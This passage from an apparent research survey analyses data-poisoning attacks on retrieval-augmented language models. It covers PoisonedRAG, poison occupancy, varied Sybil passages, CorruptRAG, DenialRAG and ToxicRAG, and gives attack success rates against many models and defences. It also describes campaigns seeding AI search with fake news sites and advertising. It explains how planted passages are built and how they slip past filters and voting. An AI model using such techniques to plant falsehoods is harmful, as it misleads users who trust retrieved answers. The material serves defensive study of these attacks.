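A developer can also train the reader directly on retrieved sets that contain falsehoods. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023) did this in *Why So Gullible?* with FiD (Fusion-in-Decoder), a small reader that encodes each passage separately with the question, then writes an answer from all the encodings. They created false passages by replacing the correct answer with a random name of the same type, such as Kobe Bryant for Michael Jordan. They also gave the reader a discriminator, a one-layer network that uses a passage's encoding to estimate the probability that someone has altered the passage.

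The reader and the discriminator learn together, by reducing the sum of three losses:

*L* = *L*(answer) + *L*(label) + *L*(contrast)

*L*(answer) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reader assigns to the correct answer, as in ordinary training. *L*(label) is the average, over all passages, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the discriminator assigns to the correct label, "altered" or "original". The last term compares the passages with one another:

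*L*(contrast) = −log [ Σ over altered passages of exp(*s*) / Σ over all passages of exp(*s*) ]

where *s* is the discriminator's score for a passage being altered. Suppose that one passage in five is false. If the discriminator gives all five a score of 0.5, the fraction is 1/5 and the loss is 1.61. If it gives the false passage 0.9 and the others 0.1, the fraction is 0.36 and the loss falls to 1.03. The researchers included this term because original passages usually outnumber altered ones, and a discriminator that labelled nearly everything "original" would do fairly well on *L*(label) alone. In their tests on a smaller sample, all three terms together gave better answers on average than *L*(answer) with either of the other two.

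The table shows the percentage of Natural Questions answered exactly right from five passages. Only about half of the passages contained an answer that the researchers could replace, so the share of false passages among these was about twice the overall share. The last two columns are for GPT-3.5. Hong and colleagues added the discriminator's verdicts to its prompt and did not train the model.

| Altered, of all passages | Altered, of passages with a replaceable answer | FiD | FiD with discriminator | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 with discriminator's verdicts |
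|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 63.3 | 63.2 | 53.2 | 56.3 |
| 15% | 30% | 47.7 | 51.8 | 45.0 | 49.2 |
| 25% | 50% | 40.0 | 45.6 | 37.8 | 41.6 |
| 35% | 75% | 30.6 | 36.4 | 24.2 | 28.6 |

The discriminator raised FiD's score by 4 to 6 points whenever there were altered passages and barely lowered it when there were none. This recovered only a small part of the loss. At the highest level, GPT-3.5 scored 28.6% with the discriminator's output, below the 36.8% it scored with no passages. The discriminator was nearly always right when it labelled a passage as altered (96% of the time at the 25% level), but it missed about a third of the altered passages.

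Replacing a name also leaves traces that a more careful forger would avoid. One altered passage said that Patrick Denham and his wife Gaye Raymond founded Victoria's Secret, so the wife still had the real founder's surname. When Hong and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite the passages, the discriminator's benefit to FiD on Natural Questions shrank to between 1.2 and 2.3 points, even though they had retrained the discriminator on false passages written by GPT-3.5. A reader trained this way may learn to recognise a particular method of forgery, which would help little against an attacker who uses another.

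Jin and colleagues' training results raise a similar doubt. They trained Llama 2 7B on 3,000 questions accompanied by passages, some of them misleading, and tested it on sets with equal numbers of truthful and misleading passages. Its replies contained 69.8% of the correct answer's words, compared with 55.5% after ordinary training and 42.6% with no further training. Because the numbers of passages were equal, counting them cannot explain the gain. But the truthful passages came from Wikipedia and the misleading ones from ChatGPT, so the model may have learned to tell the two sources apart.

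### Does minority corruption teach voting?

If the truth is usually in the majority during training, a reader model can do well by giving the most frequent answer. Suppose that five passages each contain an answer, that each is false with probability *f* independently of the others, and that all the false ones give the same wrong answer. A majority vote is then right 97% of the time at *f* = 15%, 84% at 30%, 50% at 50% and 10% at 75%. At 15%, fewer than 3 questions in 100 would separate a model that recognised every false passage from one that took a majority vote. Training on such data therefore puts little pressure on a model to learn more than voting, but if an attacker plants three of the five passages, the majority vote is wrong every time.

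A test of voting among models shows how minority corruption can hide this weakness. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) compares a simple majority vote among five agents with a defence in which the agents write an answer together. The methods differed by an average of 0.1 points when one or two agents were corrupted, but the collaborative method was 25.1 points better when three or four were. On one benchmark, three corrupted agents cut the accuracy of majority voting with Llama 3.3 70B to 0.8%, while the collaborative method kept 89.1%. A reader's training data could hide such a difference if it contained only minority corruption, although these agents were voting and had not been trained on the corrupted cases.

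In some published training sets, passages that support the true answer are not the majority. *The Distracting Effect* (2025), for instance, trained two small Llama models on five passages per question, most of them chosen because they were likely to distract the model. Those passages are irrelevant rather than false, so they do not repeatedly support the same false answer.

| Training set | Passages used in training | Does the most frequent answer tend to be right? |
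|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 15%, 25% or 35% altered; about 30%, 50% or 75% of those with a replaceable answer | Yes at the lowest level; at the others it depends on whether the false answers agree |
| Jin and colleagues | Truthful, irrelevant and misleading; no training ratio given, but equal numbers of truthful and misleading in the test | Unclear |
| *The Distracting Effect* | One relevant and four distracting in half of the examples, five distracting in the rest | Not a test of this, since the passages are not falsified |
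| Schuster and colleagues | Two conflicting tables, one of them repeated at random | No, because either answer may be the repeated one |

Training at Hong and colleagues' higher levels could even teach the reader to choose the less frequent answer. That choice is rewarded if three quarters of the answers are false and agree with one another, but it would fail on honest passages that support one another. However, Hong and colleagues drew the replacement names at random, so the false passages may not have agreed. When every false passage names a different person, the truth can be the most frequent answer even though most passages are wrong. False passages that all repeat one name chosen by an attacker are therefore harder to resist than the same number of random errors.

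They also trained a separate model for each level of corruption and tested it at that level, reasoning that a developer could sample the web to estimate how much misleading information it contains. Like the estimates of π and *c*, that figure would not hold for a question an attacker has targeted. The experiment therefore does not show how a reader trained at 15% would do at 35%. *ReliableRAG* (2026) comes closer by raising the share of misinformation at test time, and finds that two earlier defences, CrAM and Exclusion, lose much of their accuracy. It does not vary the share in training, so the decline could have other causes.

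The claim that training a reader on minority corruption rewards voting is an inference, because none of these experiments trains a reader this way and then tests it on majority corruption. Li and colleagues' results support part of the claim, since the model's preferences changed when they changed the majority in the training data. But such training cannot have created the preference for repeated answers, because Schuster and colleagues found that preference in 13 general-purpose models without giving them any such training. At most, the training would preserve or strengthen an existing tendency.

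A direct test would be to train copies of one reader on the same questions, each with a different mixture of passages (no corruption, minority corruption, an even split or majority corruption), and then test every copy on all four mixtures. The false passages for each question would have to agree with one another and come from the same kind of writer as the true ones, so that the reader could not tell them apart by style. If the argument is right, the reader trained on minority corruption should do well while the false passages are outnumbered, but its accuracy should fall sharply when they are not. The accuracy of the reader trained on an even split should fall much less, because counting passages would never have helped it in training.

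## How a few planted passages come to dominate what the model reads

To exploit a reader's preference for repeated answers, an attacker first has to get several passages into the retrieved set. An attacker who knows the question can do this by writing passages that the retriever will rank highly for it, even when the collection holds millions of passages and the reader receives only five. In PoisonedRAG, five planted passages per question made the system give the attacker's answer to at least 90% of the targeted questions in each of three large collections.

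### Two conditions for a planted passage

Zou and colleagues began by writing the attacker's aim as a formula. The attacker chooses *M* questions and a false answer for each, and looks for the set of planted passages *G* that maximises

(1/*M*) × Σ I[ reader(*Q*ᵢ, top-k(*Q*ᵢ, *D* ∪ *G*)) = *R*ᵢ ]

*D* ∪ *G* is the original collection with the planted passages added, and top-k is the retrieved set for question *Q*ᵢ. I is 1 if the reader gives the false answer *R*ᵢ and 0 otherwise, so the whole expression is the ASR over all attacked questions.

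The attacker cannot maximise this directly without seeing the collection or querying the reader, so Zou and colleagues replaced it with two conditions on each passage. The retrieval condition requires the passage to rank among the top *k* for its question. The generation condition requires a model given only that passage to give the false answer. They reasoned that a passage that produces the false answer on its own is also more likely to produce it alongside other passages.

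The two conditions, ranking high and persuading the model, can conflict. A copy of the question would rank very high, since no text is more similar to it, but it contains no answer. A fluent false article might persuade the model and still rank below the accurate pages. PoisonedRAG avoids this by building each passage from two parts, one that resembles the question and one that states the falsehood. A language model writes the second part as a few sentences of ordinary prose. For the question of who runs OpenAI, it wrote that Tim Cook had left Apple to lead OpenAI. An attacker without access to the retriever uses the question itself as the first part, while one who has the retriever's parameters can compute a first part that makes the whole passage match the question more closely.

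### What PoisonedRAG achieved

Zou and colleagues attacked 100 questions in each of three collections. The Natural Questions collection held 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages, and the HotpotQA collection, whose questions require facts from more than one article, held 5,233,329. MS MARCO held 8,841,823 passages from web pages. Before the attack, the reader, Google's PaLM 2, answered 70%, 80% and 83% of the questions correctly, respectively. The researchers planted five passages for each question, and the retriever returned five.

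Zou and colleagues also planted the parts of a passage separately to see what each contributed. The table gives the ASR over all attacked questions for an attacker without access to the retriever and, in brackets, the share of the five retrieved passages that were planted.

| Planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 3% (100%) | 6% (100%) | 2% (100%) |
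| False statement only | 69% (48%) | 100% (99%) | 57% (36%) |
| Both parts | 97% (96%) | 99% (100%) | 91% (89%) |

Copies of the question filled every place in the retrieved set but changed almost no answers. The false statements alone worked well on HotpotQA, but legitimate passages kept most of them out of the retrieved set on one of the other two collections and about half on the other. Access to the retriever's parameters made little difference to the full attack, which succeeded with that access on 97%, 94% and 90% of the questions in the three collections.

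Other models did no better. Across eight models, including GPT-4, the attacker without access to the retriever succeeded on 88% to 99% of questions. The attack also worked, though less often, on systems with extra steps for judging retrieved text. Self-RAG, which trains a model to reflect on its passages and its own answers, gave the attacker's answer on 73% to 87% of questions. An agent that could search repeatedly before answering did so on 52% to 72%.

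These rates may be slightly too high, because Zou and colleagues counted any reply that contained the false answer. When they checked GPT-4's replies on Natural Questions by hand, the attack's success rate fell from 97% to 92%. One reply said that John Williams wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera* "in an alternate universe", then correctly named Andrew Lloyd Webber. On other questions, the attack failed because the retriever also returned an honest passage, or because the planted passage mentioned the correct answer.

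Two simple countermeasures did not stop the attack. Deleting exact duplicates had no effect, since the language model had worded each false statement differently. Rephrasing the user's question before the search lowered the attack success rate on Natural Questions only from 97% to 87%, because a passage that matches one wording of a question usually matches another.

An operator would also have trouble noticing the attack from the system's accuracy on an ordinary test set. Only three of 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted brought up a planted passage, and none of the answers changed.

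### Poison occupancy

Li, Guo and Xu (2027), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, a paper for The Web Conference 2027, separate the share of the collection that an attacker controls from the share of the retrieved set. They call the number of planted passages in the retrieved set the poison occupancy:

*m*ₖ(*q*) = | top-k(*q*, *D* ∪ *G*) ∩ *G* |

The vertical bars mean "the number of passages in", and ∩ means the passages that are both retrieved and planted. An occupancy of three out of five means the attacker planted a majority of the retrieved passages.

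The earlier bridge example shows how an attacker's share of the retrieved passages can far exceed their share of the collection. Suppose the five honest passages that best match the question score 0.88, 0.81, 0.74, 0.70 and 0.66, and an attacker plants three that score 0.90, 0.86 and 0.85. The retriever returns the three planted passages and the two best honest ones, so the occupancy is three. If the collection is the one for Natural Questions, the attacker has added about one passage for every 900,000 in it, but supplies 60% of the passages the reader receives.

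The planted passages compete only with the few honest passages that closely address the same question. The millions of others are about different subjects and score lower, so they do not affect this result. Zou and colleagues' results support this. When they moved the same questions to a collection of 21,015,324 Wikipedia passages, the attack success rate was 95%, 100% and 94%, close to the 97%, 99% and 91% in the smaller collections.

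PoisonedRAG's main results show little about how a model weighs planted passages against honest ones, because the model saw almost no honest ones. On Natural Questions, an average of 4.8 of the five retrieved passages were planted. To study a mixed set, an experimenter has to plant fewer passages than the retriever returns.

### How often the planted passages form a majority

Li, Guo and Xu planted three passages per question and had the retriever return five, so at least two of the five were always unplanted. They drew 1,000 questions from Natural Questions and used Qwen2.5-7B as the reader. The same model generated a plausible wrong answer to each question and wrote three short encyclopedia-style passages stating that answer in different words.

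A keyword search picked 50 candidate passages from the collection, and the researchers added the three planted passages. Contriever, the retriever that Zou and colleagues also used, then ranked all the candidates and passed the top five to the reader model. Four runs gave 4,000 cases.

This set-up favours the attacker because the planted passages skip the keyword search. In a second test, the researchers therefore added them to the full collection, where they had to get through that search like any other passage.

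| | Planted passages added to the 50 candidates | Planted passages in the full collection |
|---|---|---|
| At least one planted passage retrieved | 94.1% | 76.6% |
| All three retrieved | 52.9% | 19.9% |
| ASR, where at least one was retrieved | 57.6% | 51.3% |

Over all attacked questions, the ASR was 54.7% in the first test. In the second, questions where a planted passage was retrieved contributed about 39 percentage points to the ASR (0.766 × 0.513). Searching the full collection therefore protected many questions, mainly by keeping out every planted passage. When at least one got through, the reader was nearly as likely as before to give the false answer, even though planted passages were in the majority far less often.

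Other undefended systems gave similar results. Among cases with a planted passage in the retrieved set, the ASR was 52.8% with Llama 3.1 8B and also 52.8% with the newer Qwen3.5-9B. It rose to 73.5% with Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA. (Li, Guo and Xu designed these tests to evaluate their own defence, CoordGuard, which "Defences that treat close agreement as a warning" covers.)

All these reader models are small by current standards, and Zou and colleagues' are old. But there is no sign that size alone protects a model. In Jeripity Venkata's test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 almost always repeated an invented sentence when it was the only text they were given.

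### The first planted passage does most of the damage

To isolate the effect of occupancy, Li, Guo and Xu kept each question and its honest passages fixed and varied only the number of planted passages, from zero to three. Each of their four runs used between 510 and 530 questions. Comparing different questions, some with one planted passage and some with three, would not isolate the effect, because an attacker probably gets three passages retrieved most easily when few honest pages cover the subject, and those questions may be harder anyway.

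Zou and colleagues ran a similar test with one to five of their own planted passages. In both tests the researchers set the occupancy themselves, so the ASR over all questions equals the ASR over questions with a planted passage in every row except the first.

| Poison occupancy (of five) | Li, Guo and Xu, Natural Questions | Zou and colleagues, Natural Questions | Zou and colleagues, HotpotQA | Zou and colleagues, MS MARCO |
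|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| 1 | 48.4% | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 57.8% | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | not tested | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | not tested | 100% | 100% | 99% |

In Li, Guo and Xu's test, the first planted passage raised the ASR by 42.0 percentage points, the second by 5.9 and the third by 3.5. The first was therefore responsible for about four fifths of the total rise. (The 6.4% at zero occupancy probably arises because the model that invented the wrong answers is also the reader, and sometimes makes the same mistake unprompted.)

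Qwen2.5-7B gave the attacker's answer almost half the time when one of the five passages was planted, and 58% of the time when three of the five stated it. If every honest passage stated the correct answer, a model that simply counted passages would never give the attacker's answer with one planted passage and would always give it with three.

One likely reason for the first result is that many honest passages contain no answer. A passage can rank high for discussing the right subject even if it doesn't mention the fact in question. Even with nothing planted, Qwen2.5-7B answered only 32.8% of the questions correctly. If four passages describe a bridge and only the planted one gives an opening date, no other date competes with the false one. This would also explain why a single false passage had less effect in Park and Lee's experiment. That experiment used only questions that the models had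 already answered correctly from the passages, so the false passage usually had to compete with a correct answer. Li, Guo and Xu do not report how many of their honest passages stated an answer, so this explanation is an inference.

Deployed systems also seem to be weakest where honest answers are missing. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which studies online disinformation, calls subjects with little or no mainstream coverage "data voids". In GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about such subjects and counted 128 answers from each. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-directed or Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of its answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71%. The researchers looked for data voids, so these rates do not apply to ordinary questions.

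The second result, that three planted passages out of five often failed, has several possible causes. A refusal or a different wrong answer counts as a failed attack. Some of the invented answers may also have been too implausible for the reader model to repeat. Unlike Zou and colleagues, Li, Guo and Xu did not first check that each passage alone could make a model give the invented answer.

### What the extra passages add

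The two tests found similar effects from one planted passage but different effects from adding more. On Natural Questions, going from one to three added 9 points in Li, Guo and Xu's test and 36 points in Zou and colleagues'. The tests used different readers, questions and planted passages. Zou and colleagues' system also answered 70% of its questions correctly before the attack, about twice the share in the other test, which suggests that its honest passages stated the correct answer more often. If so, the planted passages had more correct passages to outweigh, which could explain why adding more of them had a larger effect. The available tests can't separate this from the effect of a different reader.

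Planting more passages also makes it more likely that at least one reaches the reader. In the full-collection test, at least one of the three planted passages was retrieved 76.6% of the time, and all three were retrieved 19.9% of the time. Li, Guo and Xu do not report how often at least two were retrieved, but that figure must lie between the other two. The average number of planted passages retrieved is the sum of these three rates, so it is between 1.16 and 1.73. Each planted passage therefore reached the reader between 39% and 58% of the time on average, compared with 76.6% for at least one of the three.

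At a success rate of 48.4% for a single retrieved passage, planting just one would succeed on roughly 19% to 28% of attacked questions, compared with about 39% for planting all three. Most of that gain comes from the higher chance of retrieval, which by itself would raise the success rate to 37%. The estimate combines two tests and applies only to a system with no defence. It slightly understates what a lone passage can do, since that passage would not have to compete with two others for a place among the retrieved passages.

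Extra passages matter more when the system takes a vote. In the same experiments, two voting defences held up fairly well against one planted passage but failed against three (see "Defences that take a vote among passages"). An attacker who expects no such defence may not need the extra passages. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), for example, allows only one planted passage per question (see "Poisoning with varied passages, and with only one").

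If one planted passage causes most of the harm, retrieving more honest passages should help less than it would if the model followed the majority. When Li, Guo and Xu planted three passages, their undefended reader had an ASR of 53.1% with three passages retrieved, 54.3% with five and 52.4% with ten, counting only questions where the retriever returned a planted passage. In a separate run with 20 passages, the ASR was 51.7%, although the attacker controlled at most 15% of the set. PoisonedRAG was less effective when Zou and colleagues retrieved 50 passages, but its five planted passages, a tenth of the set, still succeeded on 41% of all attacked HotpotQA questions. Reading 50 passages for every question also takes much more computation.

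### Campaigns against AI search in 2026

On the open web, an attacker can publish whole sites instead of inserting passages into a test collection. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reported for NPR that ChatGPT was picking up such sites in its answers about key US House races, while Google's products avoided promoting them.

Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) summarises NPR's test, in which ChatGPT cited at least one article from a network of such sites in 19 responses, about half of the total. Ten of the sites, part of a group of 37 that the security firm VisionHeight had identified, each promoted one Democratic candidate. One of them, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the candidate Sean McCann. When NPR asked which candidates in McCann's district cared about affordability,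 ChatGPT put McCann first and cited the Beacon.

Each of the ten candidates also had a second site devoted solely to them, which published opinion articles urging people to vote for them. A retrieval system that found both sites would have two apparent sources that may share an origin, though NPR could not identify the operators. The test also counted citations, a weaker measure than ASR. It does not show that the articles were false, or that ChatGPT would have answered differently without them.

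A Chinese case comes closer to the laboratory attacks, because the claim was plainly false. Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) describes agencies that publish large numbers of disguised advertisements, made-up reviews and advice from invented experts where AI systems are likely to find them. AI platforms had recommended a smart wristband that did not exist.

The agencies measure their work much as researchers measure an attack, by asking the AI system a question before and after the campaign. They count the job as done if the client's brand now appears. Lian Yunbo of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology told the newspaper that a claim is more likely to come out looking like consensus when it is heavily repeated, neatly formatted and apparently supported by many sources. The newspaper gives no success rate for these campaigns, but it reports that the trade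 continued after being publicly exposed in March 2026 and that some agencies now sell the same service as "source management".

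## Poisoning with varied passages, and with only one

The five passages that PoisonedRAG plants for each question resemble one another, so a defence can look for the resemblance. Newer attacks avoid this resemblance by varying the passages or planting only one. On small models with no defence, a single well-written passage succeeds about as often as five, so an attacker needs neither visible repetition nor a majority. Several passages still help against a system that takes a vote. Every attack success rate (ASR) in this section is a share of all attacked questions.

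### Copies and variations

Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, planted six passages per question, which were either near-identical copies of one text or six texts supporting the same false answer in different words. They call the varied ones polymorphic Sybil passages, after the attack in which one party poses as many. To keep retrieval from affecting the comparison, they gave the reader model, Qwen2.5-72B, a fixed set of ten passages for each of 500 questions: the six planted ones, two that supported the correct answer and two others.

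| Reader's reply | Six near-identical copies | Six varied passages |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 16.4% | 19.2% |
| Attacker's answer (ASR) | 4.0% | 22.8% |
| No answer | 38.2% | 30.8% |
| A different wrong answer | 41.4% | 27.2% |

The copies reduced accuracy as much as the varied passages did, but they rarely produced the attacker's intended answer. In Schuster and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, an exact copy of a table strongly moved every model towards the table's answer. The results may differ because their models had to choose between two options, while Qwen2.5-72B could decline or answer something else, and usually did. The copies may also have produced the intended answer less often than the varied passages because they gave the attacker one attempt at a persuasive text instead of six. Lee and Kim did not test either explanation.

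Across five readers and a larger set of 2,982 questions, the varied passages reached an ASR of only 16% to 22%, although they outnumbered the correct ones three to one. PoisonedRAG's rates were far higher, but its planted passages left almost no room for genuine ones. Lee and Kim also counted an attack as successful only if the reply matched the false answer exactly. When they checked 100 of their passage groups by hand, only 76 fully supported the false answer, so better passages might have raised the ASR.

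ASR doesn't measure all of the harm. Qwen2.5-72B and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, had almost the same ASR (21.2% and 21.0%). Qwen declined to answer 36.0% of the questions and gpt-oss only 19.5%, but gpt-oss gave other wrong answers 41.0% of the time, partly because its replies sometimes ran past the length limit.

Varied wording also defeats simple filters. A filter that flags passages sharing at least 60% of their words caught every group of copies but none of the varied groups. A filter that compares the passages' vectors caught 98.6% of the varied groups at a loose setting, but it also flagged 12.1% of honest pairs on the same topic. At the strictest setting, it flagged 0.2% of honest pairs but caught only 2.0% of the varied groups.

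### Divide and Doubt

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Divide and Doubt*, tested varied passages against published defences. Their attack plants five passages per question. Four support the false answer with different styles and arguments, and the fifth casts doubt on the evidence for the correct answer without naming that answer. They compared this attack with PoisonedRAG, using the same false answers, passage-writing model and full Wikipedia collections for both.

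The test covered 100 questions from HotpotQA and 100 from Natural Questions, three small open-weight readers (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B) and nine system configurations, eight of them with a defence. An attack succeeded only if the reply contained the false answer and left out the correct one, a stricter criterion than Zou and colleagues used. The table gives the ASR on HotpotQA, averaged over the three readers, for an attacker without access to the retriever.

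| System | PoisonedRAG | Divide and Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| InstructRAG | 79.0% | 81.3% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 92.7% | 92.3% |
| RAGDefender | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| RobustRAG | 68.3% | 69.7% |
| Astute RAG | 48.0% | 63.0% |
| RAGuard | 5.7% | 63.7% |
| TrustRAG | 2.3% | 29.0% |
| SeCon-RAG | 2.3% | 26.3% |
| Average | 53.4% | 67.4% |

Varying the passages barely helped the attack where PoisonedRAG already succeeded. The large gains came against TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG, which group retrieved passages by similarity and discard suspicious clusters, and against RAGuard, which removes passages with statistically odd wording or an unusually close match to the question. On Natural Questions the average gain was smaller, from 54.1% to 60.6%, and PoisonedRAG did better in 9 of the 27 combinations of reader and system.

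Chen and colleagues then removed their limits on how much wording the planted passages could share. Against TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG, the ASR with Qwen2.5-7B fell from 43.6% to 26.5%, because the filter in those defences kept only 42.9% of the retrieved planted passages, down from 90.5%. With no defence, the ASR hardly changed (93.0% with the limits and 94.8% without). The variety therefore helped the passages get past the filter but did not make them more persuasive. Lee and Kim found a large effect on the reader, but they compared varied passages with exact copies, whereas Chen and colleagues' less varied passages were already paraphrases.

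Using one of the planted passages to cast doubt, rather than to support the false answer, raised the average ASR by 6.4 to 7.3 points whether the attacker planted two, three, four or five passages. The total number of planted passages stayed the same, so a larger majority for the false answer cannot explain the gain.

The attack still depends on retrieval. In a separate run, replacing the Contriever retriever with the older DPR cut the share of planted passages that were retrieved from 85.9% to 42.6%, and the average ASR from 58.9% to 40.8%.

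### A false claim in small doses

In *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026) took variation further by spreading a false claim over five passages of mostly harmless background, some of which only hint at the false answer. They ran the attack in 108 configurations and used regression to estimate how much each choice changed the ASR when the others stayed the same.

| Change to the system | Average change in ASR |
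|---|---|
| Planted passages in both of two databases, not just one | +11.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120b as the reader instead of Llama 4 Scout | +8.8 points |
| Five passages retrieved instead of two | +7.6 points |
| A retriever that follows links between documents instead of keyword search | −6.4 points |
| A second database without additional poisoning | −8.4 points |

The second database was a copy of the first, so it contained no new evidence. It may have helped by crowding out the planted passages, or by repeating the genuine ones, so that the reader's tendency to choose repeated answers favoured the correct answer.

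Pereira and colleagues conclude that weak signals add up when the reader sees several of them. Their evidence is indirect, because retrieving more passages also raises the chance that the most explicit of the five is retrieved, and they did not test the passages one at a time. They also scored how visible the falsehood was in each passage and found that most of the text counted as normal, unlike the text of an earlier, more direct attack. They chose the scoring weights themselves, so this is only rough evidence that inspecting passages individually would miss the attack.

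### One passage that explains away the others

A single planted passage usually competes with only some of the retrieved passages, because the others don't support the correct answer. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* used GPT-4o-mini to check the top five passages for 50 questions from Natural Questions before any attack, and found that for most questions fewer than three supported the correct answer. This fits the earlier explanation of why the first planted passage causes most of the damage.

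The paper's attack, CorruptRAG, plants one passage that presents the correct answer as outdated and the false one as the latest finding. Against four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, it succeeded on 84% to 98% of questions. A single PoisonedRAG passage, which just states the false answer, succeeded on 52% to 83%.

The difference grew with more passages containing the correct answer. On Natural Questions, the ASR of the single PoisonedRAG passage fell from 69% to 14%, as one would expect of a reader that follows the majority, while CorruptRAG's fell only from 97% to 80%. The odds calculation for independent witnesses may explain why. Passages that support the correct answer count against the false one only if they are more likely to exist when the correct answer is true than when the false one is. If many sources were out of date, they would all still give the old answer, so a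 reader that accepts this explanation has no reason to change its answer when it sees more of them.

*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) tested a blunter approach in which the planted passage names the correct answer and rejects it for an invented reason. For example, the fourth season of the television series *Chicago Fire* has 23 episodes, but the planted passage gives 24 and dismisses 23 as a count that treated a two-part finale as one episode. Earlier one-passage attacks had tended to avoid mentioning the correct answer because doing so might lead the model to give it.

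Naming the correct answer helped the attacker. Averaged over four models and three collections, the attack success rate was 75% for the full passage, 67% for one that mentioned a correction without naming the correct answer, and 58% for one that only asserted the false answer.

Adding honest passages did little to weaken the attack. Zhurekbay and colleagues always included the planted passage and varied the number of honest ones from none to 19. With Mistral 7B, the ASR was 87% when the planted passage was alone and 93% when it was one of 20. With Llama 3.1 8B, it was 86% and 83%. Moving the planted passage within a set of five made almost no difference. The answers of these two small models evidently did not depend on how many passages supported them.

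### A consensus inside one document

A single passage can also imitate corroboration. In Lu, Li and colleagues' *ToxicRAG* (2026), the planted document combines a story about why the old answer no longer holds with a list of institutions that supposedly endorse the new one. For the question of who played Mr Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*, the document described newly found studio contracts and claimed that the British Film Institute and four other bodies now credited Hugh Grant. The reader model answered Hugh Grant instead of the correct answer, Greg Wise.

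The five institutions all appear in one passage, and the attacker invented their agreement. If they were independent sources, each right 70% of the time, their agreement would multiply the odds that the answer is correct by (7/3)⁵, or about 69. A single passage with the same accuracy would multiply the odds by only 7/3, even if it were genuine. A reader that treats the institutions as separate sources makes the same mistake as one that counts copies of a passage as independent evidence. A filter for similar passages would have nothing to compare, and a vote among passages would count this one once.

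Lu and colleagues planted one document for each of 100 questions per collection and tested four small models. The ASR was 86% to 91% on Natural Questions, 74% to 80% on HotpotQA and 61% to 63% on MS MARCO. They also ran one-passage versions of PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG and AuthChain. AuthChain, from Chang, Li and colleagues' *One Shot Dominance* (2025), supports the false answer with made-up evidence and authority. ToxicRAG matched or beat all three in every combination of model and collection, by up to 11 points.

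It is unclear how much the invented consensus contributed. Asking for 5 or 25 institutions gave about the same ASR, which fits Schuster and colleagues' finding that a second name on the same table had little effect. Lu and colleagues did not try a version with no institutions. The claim that the old answer is out of date, which CorruptRAG also uses, may account for most of the attack's success.

The test also made retrieval easy, because the Natural Questions collection held at most 127 honest passages and the HotpotQA collection 200, instead of millions. On MS MARCO, which had 9,139 passages, the retriever returned a planted document for only 66% of questions, so the reader must have given the false answer to nearly all of those questions. Lu and colleagues did not ensure that they tested every attack on the same questions, so the smaller differences between attacks are weak evidence that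 one works better than another.

### Which newer models resist which attack

Zhurekbay and colleagues ran five one-passage attacks on eight models from four vendors: Mistral, Meta, OpenAI and DeepSeek. They used only questions that the system answered correctly before the attack. The table gives the ASR in per cent, averaged over the three collections. The last column shows the results for a prompt injection.

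| Model | Plain false claim (PoisonedRAG) | Made-up authority (AuthChain) | Denial of the correct answer (DenialRAG) | Correct answer "outdated" (CorruptRAG) | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 67 | 85 | 90 | 77 | 49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53 | 79 | 86 | 72 | 87 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51 | 73 | 85 | 80 | 87 |
| GPT-4o | 34 | 52 | 52 | 46 | 45 |
| GPT-5-mini | 47 | 60 | 74 | 77 | 88 |
| GPT-5.2 | 54 | 63 | 69 | 84 | 94 |
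| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 38 | 40 | 79 | 55 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 43 | 44 | 52 | 52 | 37 |

GPT-5.5 resisted the denial better than any other model, but it accepted the claim that the correct answer was outdated almost twice as often as it accepted the denial. DeepSeek V4 Flash was moderately vulnerable to all five attacks. GPT-5.2 did worse than the older GPT-4o on every attack, so newer models were not always safer.

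Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a strong model can check a flat contradiction against its parametric memory, but cannot use that memory to rule out newer information. Accepting an update is often right, but many questions in these collections have answers that cannot change, such as the cast of an old film. A reader could reject a supposed update to such a fact without knowing any recent news. None of these tests separates facts that change from facts that don't, so it is unknown whether GPT-5.5 makes the distinction.

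The choice of questions also matters a great deal. CorruptRAG succeeded against GPT-4o on 85% to 89% of questions in its original paper, but on only 36% to 57% when Zhurekbay and colleagues tested the same version. Their questions were probably harder to attack because the correct answer was already available to the system. Zhurekbay and colleagues did not test any Claude or Gemini models.

### One passage or five

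Zhurekbay and colleagues (2026) tested one poisoned passage, and Chen and colleagues (2026) tested five. The two studies share two readers, two question sets and a defence called RobustRAG, which has the model answer from separate groups of passages and then combines the answers by a vote (see "Defences that take a vote among passages"). The table gives the ASR from both studies with Mistral 7B.

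| Planted passages | Natural Questions, no defence | Natural Questions, RobustRAG | HotpotQA, no defence | HotpotQA, RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, plain false claim | 68% | 18% | 73% | 39% |
| One, with denial | 89% | 17% | 94% | 37% |
| Five, PoisonedRAG | 91% | 48% | 89% | 72% |
| Five, Divide and Doubt | 89% | 42% | 90% | 72% |

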